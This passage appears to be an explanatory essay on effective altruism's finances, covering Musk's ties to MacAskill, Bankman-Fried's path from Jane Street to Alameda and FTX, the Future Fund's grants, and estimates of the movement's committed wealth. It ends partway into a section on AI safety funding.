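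*What We Owe the Past*, an essay critical of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, explains that he thinks values go through periods when people can still reshape them and then harden. His main worry here is "value lock-in": whoever controls the first artificial general intelligence might use it to make their values permanent, and later generations could be unable to correct a mistake. He also fears that progress will stall because new discoveries keep getting harder to make and birth rates fall as countries grow richer. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) traces this argument partly to the Stanford economist Chad Jones.

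Musk and MacAskill are closest on AI. In 2023 Musk said that AI far smarter than any human was potentially the most pressing existential risk. MacAskill takes the same danger seriously, but he also thinks it would be a disaster if everyone survived but lived under permanently bad values. Musk had a similar fear that Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship.

Musk and MacAskill agree less about population. Musk posted in 2022 that population collapse from low birth rates was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". MacAskill also thinks larger families can be good. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), recorded that July, he objected that people who advise against having children because of their carbon footprint overlook that those children may also grow up to invent things, improve society's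 morals and enjoy their lives.

But he told Cowen that the size of today's population matters far less than avoiding extinction. By his own numbers, if 80 trillion people are still to come, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 800 million lives in expectation. A programme that raised the world's population by a tenth for one generation would add about the same number of people. Low birth rates could compete with AI as a priority only if they threatened civilisation's survival or long-term progress. Musk believes they do, so part of the disagreement is about facts.

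Musk and MacAskill differ most clearly over Mars. Musk calls a colony there "life insurance of life collectively" and wants it to be self-sufficient before a nuclear war or meteor strike on Earth. MacAskill also wants humanity to spread into space eventually. *The colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future*, a hostile review, quotes his line that there is "a moral case for space settlement". But MacAskill disagreed with Musk about settling space in the near term.

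A longtermist has several reasons to delay settling space. A Martian colony might survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but it would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that could also reach Mars. Settling space could also create new dangers. In The Conversation's *'Effective altruism' has caught on with billionaire donors*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that armies and companies would divide up the solar system and that this could end in interplanetary totalitarianism.

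### MacAskill introduces Bankman-Fried to Musk

Four months before Musk praised the book, MacAskill had messaged him to try to connect him with Bankman-Fried. According to The New York Times, MacAskill knew Musk partly through Igor Kurganov, a poker professional and effective altruist who had briefly advised Musk on charitable giving. The messages became public in September 2022, after Twitter sued Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company.

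On 29 March MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had for some time been interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and suggested a joint effort. Musk asked whether he had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion, Bove recounts in *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (2022). He said $1 billion to $3 billion would be easy, up to $8 billion was possible, and outside financing might raise the total to $15 billion, to which Musk replied, "That's a start."

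Musk then asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, adding that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". He also sent Musk a link to the Future Fund, which he said would move between $100 million and $1 billion that year. When he put the two men in touch, he said they shared interests in games, the very long-run future and buying Twitter. In the published messages, Musk responded to the money but not to the remarks about the future.

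On 25 April Michael Grimes, a banker at Morgan Stanley, recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk again, calling him an "ultra genius" and saying he had offered $5 billion. Musk was willing to meet him as long as he could avoid "a laborious blockchain debate", but doubted he had even $3 billion in cash. The two spoke by phone, and afterwards Bankman-Fried told Musk he was no longer interested, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022). Bankman-Fried later told the New York Times that he had been unsure what Musk wanted to do with Twitter.

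Bankman-Fried still owned about $100 million of Twitter stock. Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Elon, and a secret text* reports that on 5 May Musk invited him to keep this stake when the company went private. An FTX balance sheet from after the takeover listed Twitter shares, but Musk denied that he or Twitter had taken any investment from Bankman-Fried or FTX. Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried had invested, added the denial to the article and deleted a description of the two men as financial partners.

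MacAskill has since defended introducing Bankman-Fried to Musk in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He wrote that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would give him more money to donate, and that he only wanted to let the two men talk. This explains why an adviser to a charitable fund would get involved in a takeover. But besides introducing them, MacAskill set out how much Bankman-Fried could pay and personally vouched for him.

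MacAskill also stayed in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth. In 2022, half was more than $100 billion, several times the combined fortunes of Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tuna. MacAskill wrote that for a time it looked as if Musk would get serious about the pledge.

### Whether money followed the praise

Within six months of praising *Superintelligence*, Musk had pledged $10 million to FLI. This was a striking change for Musk, whose foundation had $40,121 in the bank in 2014, when Forbes put his wealth at more than $10 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk has a giant charity. Its money stays close to home*.

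In November 2021 Musk gave $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to charity without naming the recipient. The shares went to the Musk Foundation, as Alexander reported in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), and by the end of 2021 it held $9.4 billion.

Effective altruists had some reason to hope for a share of Musk's donations. *Elon Musk donates $5.7 billion*, an EA Forum repost of a Bloomberg article from February 2022, describes Kurganov as the main contact for almost all of the foundation's recent large recipients. He had co-founded a charity that raised money from poker players for cost-effective causes. Fortune (2022), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Musk had promised him more than $5 billion for charitable purposes. But Kurganov had left the foundation by mid-July, about two weeks before Musk endorsed MacAskill's book.

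The foundation's grants in three of the years around the endorsement went mostly to other things:

| Year | Total grants | Largest known grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $160 million | $55 million to St Jude Children's Research Hospital; $54 million to the X Prize Foundation, Musk's partner in a carbon-removal prize |
| 2022 | $160 million | Nearly $100 million to a nonprofit that Musk controls, to start a school and later a university; $36 million to a donor-advised fund |
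| 2024 | $474 million | $370 million to a nonprofit run by Musk's top aide, which operates a school in Texas; $35 million to a donor-advised fund |

FLI received $4 million in 2021, or 2.5 per cent of that year's grants. Alexander saw "few obvious signs" that effective altruism had influenced Musk's giving. The marketing scholar Alixandra Barasch, who has studied the movement, had come to the same view in February 2022. Her examples included a $10 million gift to Brownsville, Texas, that partly paid for murals.

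Based on figures in Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022*, longtermist causes could have received at most about $61 million from the foundation that year, when Musk made the endorsement. The school project took 62 per cent of the foundation's giving, and the $61 million is all the rest, including the untraceable money in the donor-advised fund. That is less than 1 per cent of what the foundation held at the start of the year.

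Musk's foundation gave away $193 million less than the legal minimum for 2022, according to Fortune (2024), so it had money available for longtermist causes. Its 2024 grants, reported in Newser's *Musk's $14B Charity Doesn't Have a Very Far Reach*, show no later turn towards longtermism. Musk could have given privately, as he did when he sent most of his OpenAI donations through donor-advised funds, but there is no public evidence of a large longtermist gift after August 2022.

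Musk would probably object that this is the wrong test, because he regards his companies as philanthropy. In 2017 he told a Tesla lawyer by email that he wanted a larger pay package only to put as much as possible towards "minimizing existential risk by putting the money toward Mars", adding that this was "kinda crazy, but it is true". Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, made a similar point in 2025, saying that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good".

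If SpaceX counts as spending on humanity's distant future, Musk has spent far more on it than any donor to MIRI. But he owns much of the company and profits from its success, so its budget cannot show how much he would sacrifice for future generations. The money also went to the project that MacAskill had publicly disagreed with him about.

### The charge that longtermism flattered billionaires

In *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, published three days after FTX went bankrupt, Marx (2022) explained Musk's enthusiasm by arguing that longtermism gave the "egomaniacal plots" of Silicon Valley's billionaires a "seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover". Musk wanted to colonise Mars, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wanted a trillion people living in floating space colonies. Because longtermism counts trillions of future lives, it can make either plan look more urgent than feeding people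 who are hungry now.

Marx also thought effective altruism protected the wealth behind these plans. MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but he recommends donations to effective nonprofits rather than nationalisation. Billionaires can then argue that they should keep their fortunes untaxed so they can give some of the money away. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* treats Musk's tweet as better evidence of longtermism's growing influence than the philosophical case for it.

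The order of events partly supports the critics. Musk gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and started SpaceX the next year, long before MacAskill coined the word "longtermism". He called the book a match for his philosophy and did not say it had changed his mind. Longtermism may have given him a better justification for what he was already doing, but it cannot be why he started.

Marx was less fair to MacAskill's own views, claiming that MacAskill would accept "crises, suffering and mass death in the near-term" for the sake of a huge future population. MacAskill told Cowen that he was not a utilitarian and that he tried to compromise between several moral theories. He did defend the "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one living in bliss, but only as the least bad option, because every theory in the field has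 some implausible result. An idea's popularity with billionaires also has no bearing on whether it is true.

MacAskill's best reply to the charge of flattery is that he asked a great deal of billionaires. Forethought, a research organisation, has a collection of his remarks from before the collapse that includes his appearance on *The Daily Show*, where the audience laughed when he said billionaires should give away "99% or more". He told the New York Times that persuading rich people to spend on pandemic preparedness, AI safety, bed nets and animal welfare instead of yachts was "a really good thing to do". In 2025, after Musk had helped dismantle the American government's foreign aid agency, MacAskill wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures".

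Telling people to give up nearly everything they own hardly flatters them, but this reply does not address Marx's complaint about power. Someone with Musk's $220 billion who gave away 99 per cent would still have $2.2 billion, and would have decided alone how to spend the other $217.8 billion. MacAskill also had no way to make an admirer give that much.

Musk's tweet is good evidence that he recognised his own worries in MacAskill's book, but weak evidence that he shared MacAskill's priorities. Two people can fear the same dangers and disagree about which to tackle first, and recommending a book doesn't require choosing among them. Bostrom, whose paper Musk had praised even more highly, wrote in 2025 that Musk seemed "inclined to do his own thinking and to reach his own conclusions".

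## How Sam Bankman-Fried became the model of earning to give

Sam Bankman-Fried met MacAskill as a student, and said he went into business to make a fortune he could give away. Musk, by contrast, was rich long before he read MacAskill. In a 2022 podcast in Forethought's collection, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried and the early employees of FTX had aimed to make money in order to donate it, whereas as far as he knew, Moskovitz had taken up giving only after co-founding Facebook.

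A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, so by their account he was already misusing customers' money when he made his best-known remarks about his motives. *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022) describes his earlier life in detail, but Fisher wrote it for Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had invested in FTX.

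### From animal welfare to Jane Street

Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, raised him as a utilitarian, judging actions by how much wellbeing they produce. In his first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he became a vegan and organised a campaign against factory farming. He was wondering what to do with his life when he had lunch with MacAskill near Harvard Square in 2012 (2013 according to TIME). He said he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested he could do more good by earning a lot of money and donating most of it, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald.

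According to Fisher, MacAskill made his case with arithmetic. If a charity can save a life for $2,000, a $1 million donation saves 500 people and a $1 billion donation saves half a million, provided the charity can keep saving people at that price. Bankman-Fried reasoned the same way about animals. The EA Forum's profile quotes him saying that the Humane League, an animal charity, could use his donations to hire many people and accomplish much more than if he worked there himself and "started handing out leaflets".

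MacAskill also suggested an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. Bankman-Fried worked there in the summer of 2013, returned after graduating, and reportedly gave away about half of his income. Fisher writes that the largest gifts went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, but according to the EA Forum's profile, most of the money went to animal causes. Neither source gives a sum. If he did give away half his pay, that is better evidence of sincerity than his promises as a billionaire, because he was then unknown and had no customers to impress.

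### Effective altruists staff and finance Alameda

In 2017 Bankman-Fried left his job because he thought it was too safe. He accepted an offer from MacAskill to become director of business development at the Centre for Effective Altruism. While waiting to start, he noticed that bitcoin cost far more in Asia than in the United States. At one point it sold for about $10,000 in America and $15,000 in South Korea.

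Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. The hard part here was moving the money through banks that distrusted cryptocurrency. The price gap in Japan was only about 10 per cent, but a Japanese graduate student from the effective altruism community opened an account at a rural bank that would handle the transfers.

The community also supplied most of the other things the new firm, Alameda Research, needed. Its co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) reports that she was already trading cryptocurrency, and that effective altruists had come up with the idea for the firm while discussing how to bring in donations quickly. The first 15 people Bankman-Fried hired were all effective altruists. The founders planned to donate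 half the profits and at first required employees to give away at least half their salaries.

In early 2018 Jaan Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million worth of ether, and Luke Ding, a former currency trader who also gave to the movement, lent it $6 million. The interest rate was 43 per cent, or about $50 million a year on the two loans if the rate was annual. Bankman-Fried wrote that this was a small price "in an environment where it's easy to make 1% per day", which comes to 365 per cent a year even without reinvesting the profits.

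It soon stopped being easy. Alameda lost $20 million within a month, according to internal documents described in Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022). The losses listed there add up to almost exactly that sum:

| Cause | Loss |
|---|---|
| Interest to Tallinn and Ding | $9 million |
| Fall in value of coins that Alameda had misplaced | at least $3 million |
| Failed bets against bitcoin | $3 million |
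| Fall in the price of ether while Alameda was selling Tallinn's loan | $2.5 million |
| Fee paid to Tallinn in advance | $2.2 million |

More than half of the money went to the lenders. In March they asked for their loans back. Alameda could not pay the interest it owed, but it returned about 80 per cent of the loans and negotiated a lower rate on the rest. Tallinn told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement and had recalled the money mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. His account is hard to reconcile with the documents, though he may not have seen them.

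Tallinn could have lent at 43 per cent interest purely for profit, but Alameda could hardly have borrowed so much elsewhere. Cryptocurrency investors outside the movement had not taken the founders seriously, and TIME's sources considered even these terms favourable. Nishad Singh, who joined early, told Fisher that "everything was EA to start with". Fisher claims that the arbitrage quickly made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, but by its own figures Alameda made $15 million in four months and then lost more than that.

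### Why he thought an altruist should gamble

At Jane Street, Bankman-Fried learned to compare bets by expected value. A certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100 both have an expected value of $50, so a "risk-neutral" trader is indifferent between them. Most people would take the certain $50. They have a good reason to prefer certainty when the sums are large, because a second million dollars improves a person's life much less than the first.

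Bankman-Fried thought that extra money kept its value when it was for other people. If $2,000 saves one life, the next $2,000 saves another, and the second life matters as much as the first. "More good is more good," he told 80,000 Hours in a 2022 podcast. He guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. He completely agreed when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view.

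He described the decision to start FTX in the same terms. Alameda was already successful. He gave himself at least an 80 per cent chance of building a better exchange than existing ones, but he had no idea how to attract customers, so he put the chance of any success at 20 per cent. Nobody else at the company was as optimistic. The biggest exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, and a 20 per cent chance of earning $2 billion a year was worth $400 million a year. He lowered that figure because FTX might succeed without becoming the biggest, but he still valued the opportunity at perhaps $1 billion.

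This was not reckless, since many entrepreneurs start companies that will probably fail, and Bankman-Fried could do so without closing Alameda. He went further in his argument to Fisher, imagining a thousand people like himself, only some of whom would succeed in doing good, and saying that a starving child does not care which of them succeeds.

Suppose a thousand donors have $1 million each, and each bets all of it on a separate coin toss that pays 2.2 times the stake. About 500 lose everything, but the others have $2.2 million each, so charities can expect about $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion. The bets work out for charities because the tosses are separate and no single donor matters much. By 2022 that reasoning no longer applied to Bankman-Fried, whom Wiblin introduced as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. If he lost everything,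 there were not hundreds of similar donors whose winnings could make up for it.

### What happens when the bet is repeated

The problem gets much worse if one person keeps making the same bet. In the table, the bettor starts with $1 million and each time stakes everything on an even chance of getting 2.2 times the stake.

| Number of bets | Chance of having any money left | Wealth after winning every bet | Expected wealth |
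|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | $51.5 million | $1.61 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | $2.66 billion | $2.59 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | $7.05 trillion | $6.73 million |

Each bet raises expected wealth by 10 per cent, so ten bets multiply it about 2.6-fold. But the bettor ends up with nothing in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, so the whole average comes from the remaining one. A risk-neutral bettor never has a reason to stop, because the next bet always raises expected wealth, and one who never stops is practically certain to go broke.

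Staking a tenth of the money each time is far safer. A win adds 12 per cent and a loss takes away 10 per cent. Ten bets raise expected wealth by only about 10 per cent, but someone who loses all ten still has roughly $349,000.

Some altruists would accept the all-or-nothing version anyway. If saving a life costs $2,000, $1 million saves 500 people for certain, while ten bets save about 1,300 in expectation. If each life counts equally and each dollar does the same good, the bets are better, and refusing them looks like caring more about having personally helped someone than about how many people are helped. Effective altruists were also used to such arguments, since the longtermist case for preventing extinction depends on valuing a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

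But extra money eventually does less good. Bankman-Fried himself estimated that good uses for money might start to run out at $100 billion. Someone who starts with $10 billion passes that point after three wins. After that, another win may add little, while a loss still takes everything.

The odds are also guesses. If the true chance of winning is 45 per cent instead of 50, each dollar staked returns 99 cents on average, so the bettor loses money even in expectation. A slight overestimate can turn a good bet into a bad one, and MacAskill says he particularly noticed overconfidence in Bankman-Fried.

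Losing can also be much worse than ending up with nothing. Charities hire staff based on a donor's promises, and an exchange holds other people's savings. More than a million people lost money when FTX failed, according to MacAskill. A utilitarian has to count their losses too, so even someone who accepts risk neutrality can reject a gamble that puts other people's savings at risk.

MacAskill also rejects what he calls naive utilitarianism, the idea that promoting wellbeing is the only thing that matters. He thinks utilitarians should be extremely sceptical of reasoning that departs wildly from ordinary morality, and that nobody should be confident enough in utilitarianism to ignore common-sense prohibitions. On this view, it is wrong to gamble with customers' deposits even at excellent odds.

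Bankman-Fried's published reasoning was about risking his own career and money, and it never argued for taking other people's money. People still disagree about whether that reasoning contributed to the fraud. A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that the people who committed the fraud were mostly effective altruists and did so at least partly because of this kind of reasoning. MacAskill puts more weight on how FTX was run, with no risk department, chief financial officer or functioning board.

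### How 80,000 Hours and the press presented him

80,000 Hours had recommended earning to give to only a minority of graduates, but Bankman-Fried was a striking example of it. Wiblin told listeners that Bankman-Fried was a vegan who lived with roommates, slept on a beanbag at his office and had signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016. When Wiblin asked what might convince people who doubted he would give his money away, Bankman-Fried said he had already given $50 million to $100 million. He conceded that some would dismiss this as public relations and proposed checking again in a year.

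Wiblin did not share the doubts, partly because he thought Bankman-Fried "couldn't care less" about fast cars or yachts. MacAskill had drawn similar conclusions from Bankman-Fried's shabby clothes and Toyota Corolla. MacAskill also visited the expensive complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine others, and believed Singh's explanation that the company needed appealing housing to attract employees to the islands. But how Bankman-Fried liked to live did not show whether he would be honest with other people's money.

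MacAskill now blames a "crazy halo effect", in which people who saw that Bankman-Fried was dedicated assumed he also had integrity. Outsiders encouraged it. Before agreeing to advise the Future Fund, MacAskill asked a successful cryptocurrency investor with no connection to the movement for an opinion of Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god."

The movement also had a financial interest in thinking well of Bankman-Fried. According to Fisher, 80,000 Hours received some of the donations he made while working at Jane Street. It also belonged to Effective Ventures, a group of charities that took millions from FTX in 2022. MacAskill described himself that year as "remarkably aligned with Sam".

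Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire". An FTX advertisement quoted him as saying he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good", and he posed for magazine covers almost until FTX collapsed. Benjamin Soskis, a researcher on philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told The New York Times afterward that such donors "gain legitimation from their status as philanthropists", and that people have a strong incentive to let them make the decisions as long as they keep giving money.

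In a note added to the interview on 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the podcast had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and said "we no longer endorse that".

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, 2022) explained that the fund planned to distribute $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the total might reach $1 billion. FTX particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

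Beckstead's team wanted to find out how to give away money quickly. In an update on the EA Forum that June, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which it had made in three ways:

- **Staff choices:** the team picked 25 recipients itself and gave them about $73 million.
- **Regranting:** more than 100 people received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to recommend grants from. They had made 168, worth about $31 million. The team screened these mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.
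- **Open applications:** more than 1,700 people applied within three weeks, and 69 received about $26 million.

AI received the most grants, 76, but they totalled only $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Building the effective altruism movement received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. The AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, $1.5 million for alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department, and many grants of a few thousand dollars for students. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues invested about 25 times the AI grants' total in Anthropic shares.

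The two largest grants listed on the fund's website went to organisations with ties to the people who ran it. Longview Philanthropy, which both Beckstead and MacAskill advised, received $15 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, according to Fortune (2022). MacAskill had co-founded the Centre, and both men were trustees of it. TIME counts about $33 million in grants to organisations connected to MacAskill, a fifth of everything the fund awarded.

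These were announced awards, and it is much harder to establish how much the recipients got.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $100 million to $1 billion | Planned for the year |
| June 2022 | $132 million | Grants and investments announced |
| Before the collapse | more than $160 million | Total awarded, according to TIME |
| October 2022 | $90 million | Given through the fund, according to the FTX Foundation |
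| After the collapse | about $90 million | Promised grants that the fund would never pay |

The last figure comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg News. Subtracting it from $160 million leaves about $70 million paid. The foundation's own figure is higher, but it may have included grants due in instalments. Recipients therefore probably got between $70 million and $90 million, or about half of what the fund awarded. Gamboa (2022) reported a total of $190 million, which covered all the foundation's causes and several related nonprofits.

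So much remained unpaid because the fund had no endowment. In October 2022 Bankman-Fried said his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough to set money aside. Most of his wealth was in assets he could not readily sell, and a grant payable over three years depended on FTX's survival. In the podcast he had put the chance of ultimately giving away less than $1 billion at under 10 per cent.

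Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Grantees could not always keep money they had already received. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness group, had received $25,000 from North Dimension, one of the companies in the bankruptcy. Effective Ventures later paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A court-appointed examiner found that the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, as Molly noted on the EA Forum.

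At least two organisations had turned the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after starting its usual checks, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons. Neither would give its reasons.

### The warnings from Alameda

By early April 2018, the people running Alameda with Bankman-Fried wanted him to leave. Four executives offered to buy him out if he resigned, and threatened to quit if he refused. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

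In a spreadsheet that May, Bankman-Fried tried to calculate the damage, assigning dollar values to each employee's grief and to what the movement had lost when people left other jobs for Alameda. He concluded that the firm's net impact on the world had been "close to neutral".

Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. They said he was dishonest, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner after agreeing to hold 40 per cent. He was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American branch at the time. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations and took no action. He left the board in 2019.

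Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and had threatened Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky did not answer TIME's detailed questions, though MacAskill and Beckstead cited an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned from the law firm Mintz. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures did not publish Mintz's report, so outsiders cannot see what it found about the earlier warnings.

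In 2024, MacAskill said he had learned of the dispute only afterwards, which contradicts TIME's sources. He said people had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. He also said he did not remember threatening anyone, and that he had since asked the person concerned, who agreed the conversation was heated but did not think MacAskill had meant to intimidate them.

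His main defence was that later events seemed to prove the critics wrong. They had expected Alameda to fail, but both it and FTX became enormously successful. The investor most involved in the dispute had kept some money in the firm. In 2022 several people who had once complained about Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took grants from it or traded on FTX. One former employee wrote that saying anything more negative at that point would have been "a tremendous failure to update".

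This explains why MacAskill did not suspect a huge fraud, and the people who had warned him did not foresee one either. But FTX's success was evidence only against the prediction that Bankman-Fried would lose money, not against the complaint that he lied, because dishonest or reckless traders can still make a profit. A commenter on MacAskill's post also objected that former critics had a strong incentive to return, since staying close to FTX kept them close to its money.

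A few people remained worried. Another commenter estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing customers' funds, through hacking or bad investments rather than fraud, and advised leaving "FTX" out of the Future Fund's name. The commenter tried to raise these concerns but found others too busy, uninterested or afraid to share sensitive information. By March 2022 the commenter had halved the estimate, and later cited an audit and Sequoia's investment among the reasons for worrying less.

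## How much money was committed and how few people it came from

The Future Fund's unpaid grants were a small part of what effective altruists expected to receive. In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, meaning wealth he expected them to give away eventually. The donors still held nearly all of it, much of it in Facebook and FTX shares.

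### How Todd reached $46 billion

Todd usually took a donor's estimated fortune, or the sum a group had pledged, and multiplied it by the share he expected them to give.

| Source | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 22.5 | 90% of a fortune that Forbes put at $25 billion |
| Bankman-Fried and other FTX founders | 16.5 | Forbes' estimate of Bankman-Fried's fortune, plus his colleagues |
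| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Guess |
| Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | 20% of $2.3 billion pledged |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | |

Todd counted $16.5 billion from Bankman-Fried and the other FTX founders who planned to give, with no visible deduction. That is slightly more than Forbes's July 2021 estimate of Bankman-Fried's entire fortune. Forbes had raised its estimate from about $9 billion in April to $16.2 billion in July, after a private funding round valued FTX at $18 billion. Todd warned that the founders owned most of FTX and would probably crash the price if they tried to sell a large part of their stakes. He also thought FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value in a market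 crash, which would have taken $13.2 billion off his figure.

The figure for GiveWell's donors is a present value, meaning what their future donations are worth as a single sum today. Todd assumed donations of $100 million a year and a discount rate of 4 per cent. Even if donations continued at that level forever, they would be worth only $2.5 billion today, so he must have used a lower rate or expected them to grow.

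He called all the figures extremely rough and said the total could easily be off by $10 billion. The version 80,000 Hours posted on the EA Forum adds that he had not checked the figures with the donors.

Moskovitz, Tuna and the FTX founders accounted for $39 billion, or 85 per cent of the total. Everyone else who gave through GiveWell or had taken the Giving What We Can pledge accounted for about 8 per cent. Without FTX, the total falls to $29.6 billion, and Moskovitz and Tuna, who are married, account for 76 per cent of it.

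### The decline before FTX failed

Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the first half of 2022. By July, Open Philanthropy's available assets were down about 40 per cent since the end of 2021, according to *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022). Open Philanthropy cut its planned 2022 giving to those charities from a tentative $500 million to $350 million, still $50 million more than in 2021. In June, the charity evaluator GiveWell had lowered its own fundraising forecast from $700–800 million to $500–600 million for the same reasons (*Organizational Updates*, 2022).

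In *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, Ugarte repeated Todd's calculation of committed funds with 2022 figures and got $43 billion. This was close to Todd's estimate because growth in the FTX founders' wealth had made up for most of Moskovitz's losses. The movement had therefore become more dependent on FTX.

Both fortunes had shrunk by the time FTX failed. In the comments on *FTX Crisis* (Young, Sempere and colleagues, 2022), Ryan Carey first estimated that the movement's wealth had fallen about 70 per cent since Todd's post. Most of the remaining money depended on Moskovitz's fortune, for which Carey used Forbes' figure of $5.8 billion. Moskovitz then wrote that Bloomberg's estimate, which was roughly twice as high, was about right, except that it left out some $3 billion already in foundations (Sempere, 2022, *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*). Carey changed his estimate to a 55 per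 cent fall, which would leave about $21 billion.

Open Philanthropy still increased the grants it recommended, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It had been giving away such a small share of its assets that it could lose a large part of them and still give more.

Berger and Favaloro also explained why falling markets affect some causes more than others. Ideally, a funder would rank every grant it could make over the next 50 years by cost-effectiveness and fund them in order until the money ran out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant it could afford is the "bar", which rises when the funder gets poorer. In their example, a bed-net charity's first $10 million scores 1,100 for cost-effectiveness and its next $10 million scores 1,000, because it can expand to a place with only slightly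 less malaria. A charity researching new malaria treatments scores 2,000 for its first $10 million but only 500 for the next, because there are few suitable scientists left to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bed-net charity loses its second $10 million, while the research charity keeps all its funding.

AI safety was more like the research charity, so a fall in Facebook's share price was less of a threat to it than to bed nets. The collapse of FTX hurt AI safety more directly, because the Future Fund specialised in longtermist projects. Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would raise its bar for grants, but still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

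### What AI safety projects were awarded

Todd estimated in early 2020 that effective altruists were giving away about $420 million a year across all causes, or 0.9 per cent of the $46.1 billion he counted as committed. The Hewlett Foundation alone gave $529 million in 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*

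AI safety received a fraction of this. Stephen McAleese added up the grants of the main funders for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and an early version of his spreadsheet gave these totals:

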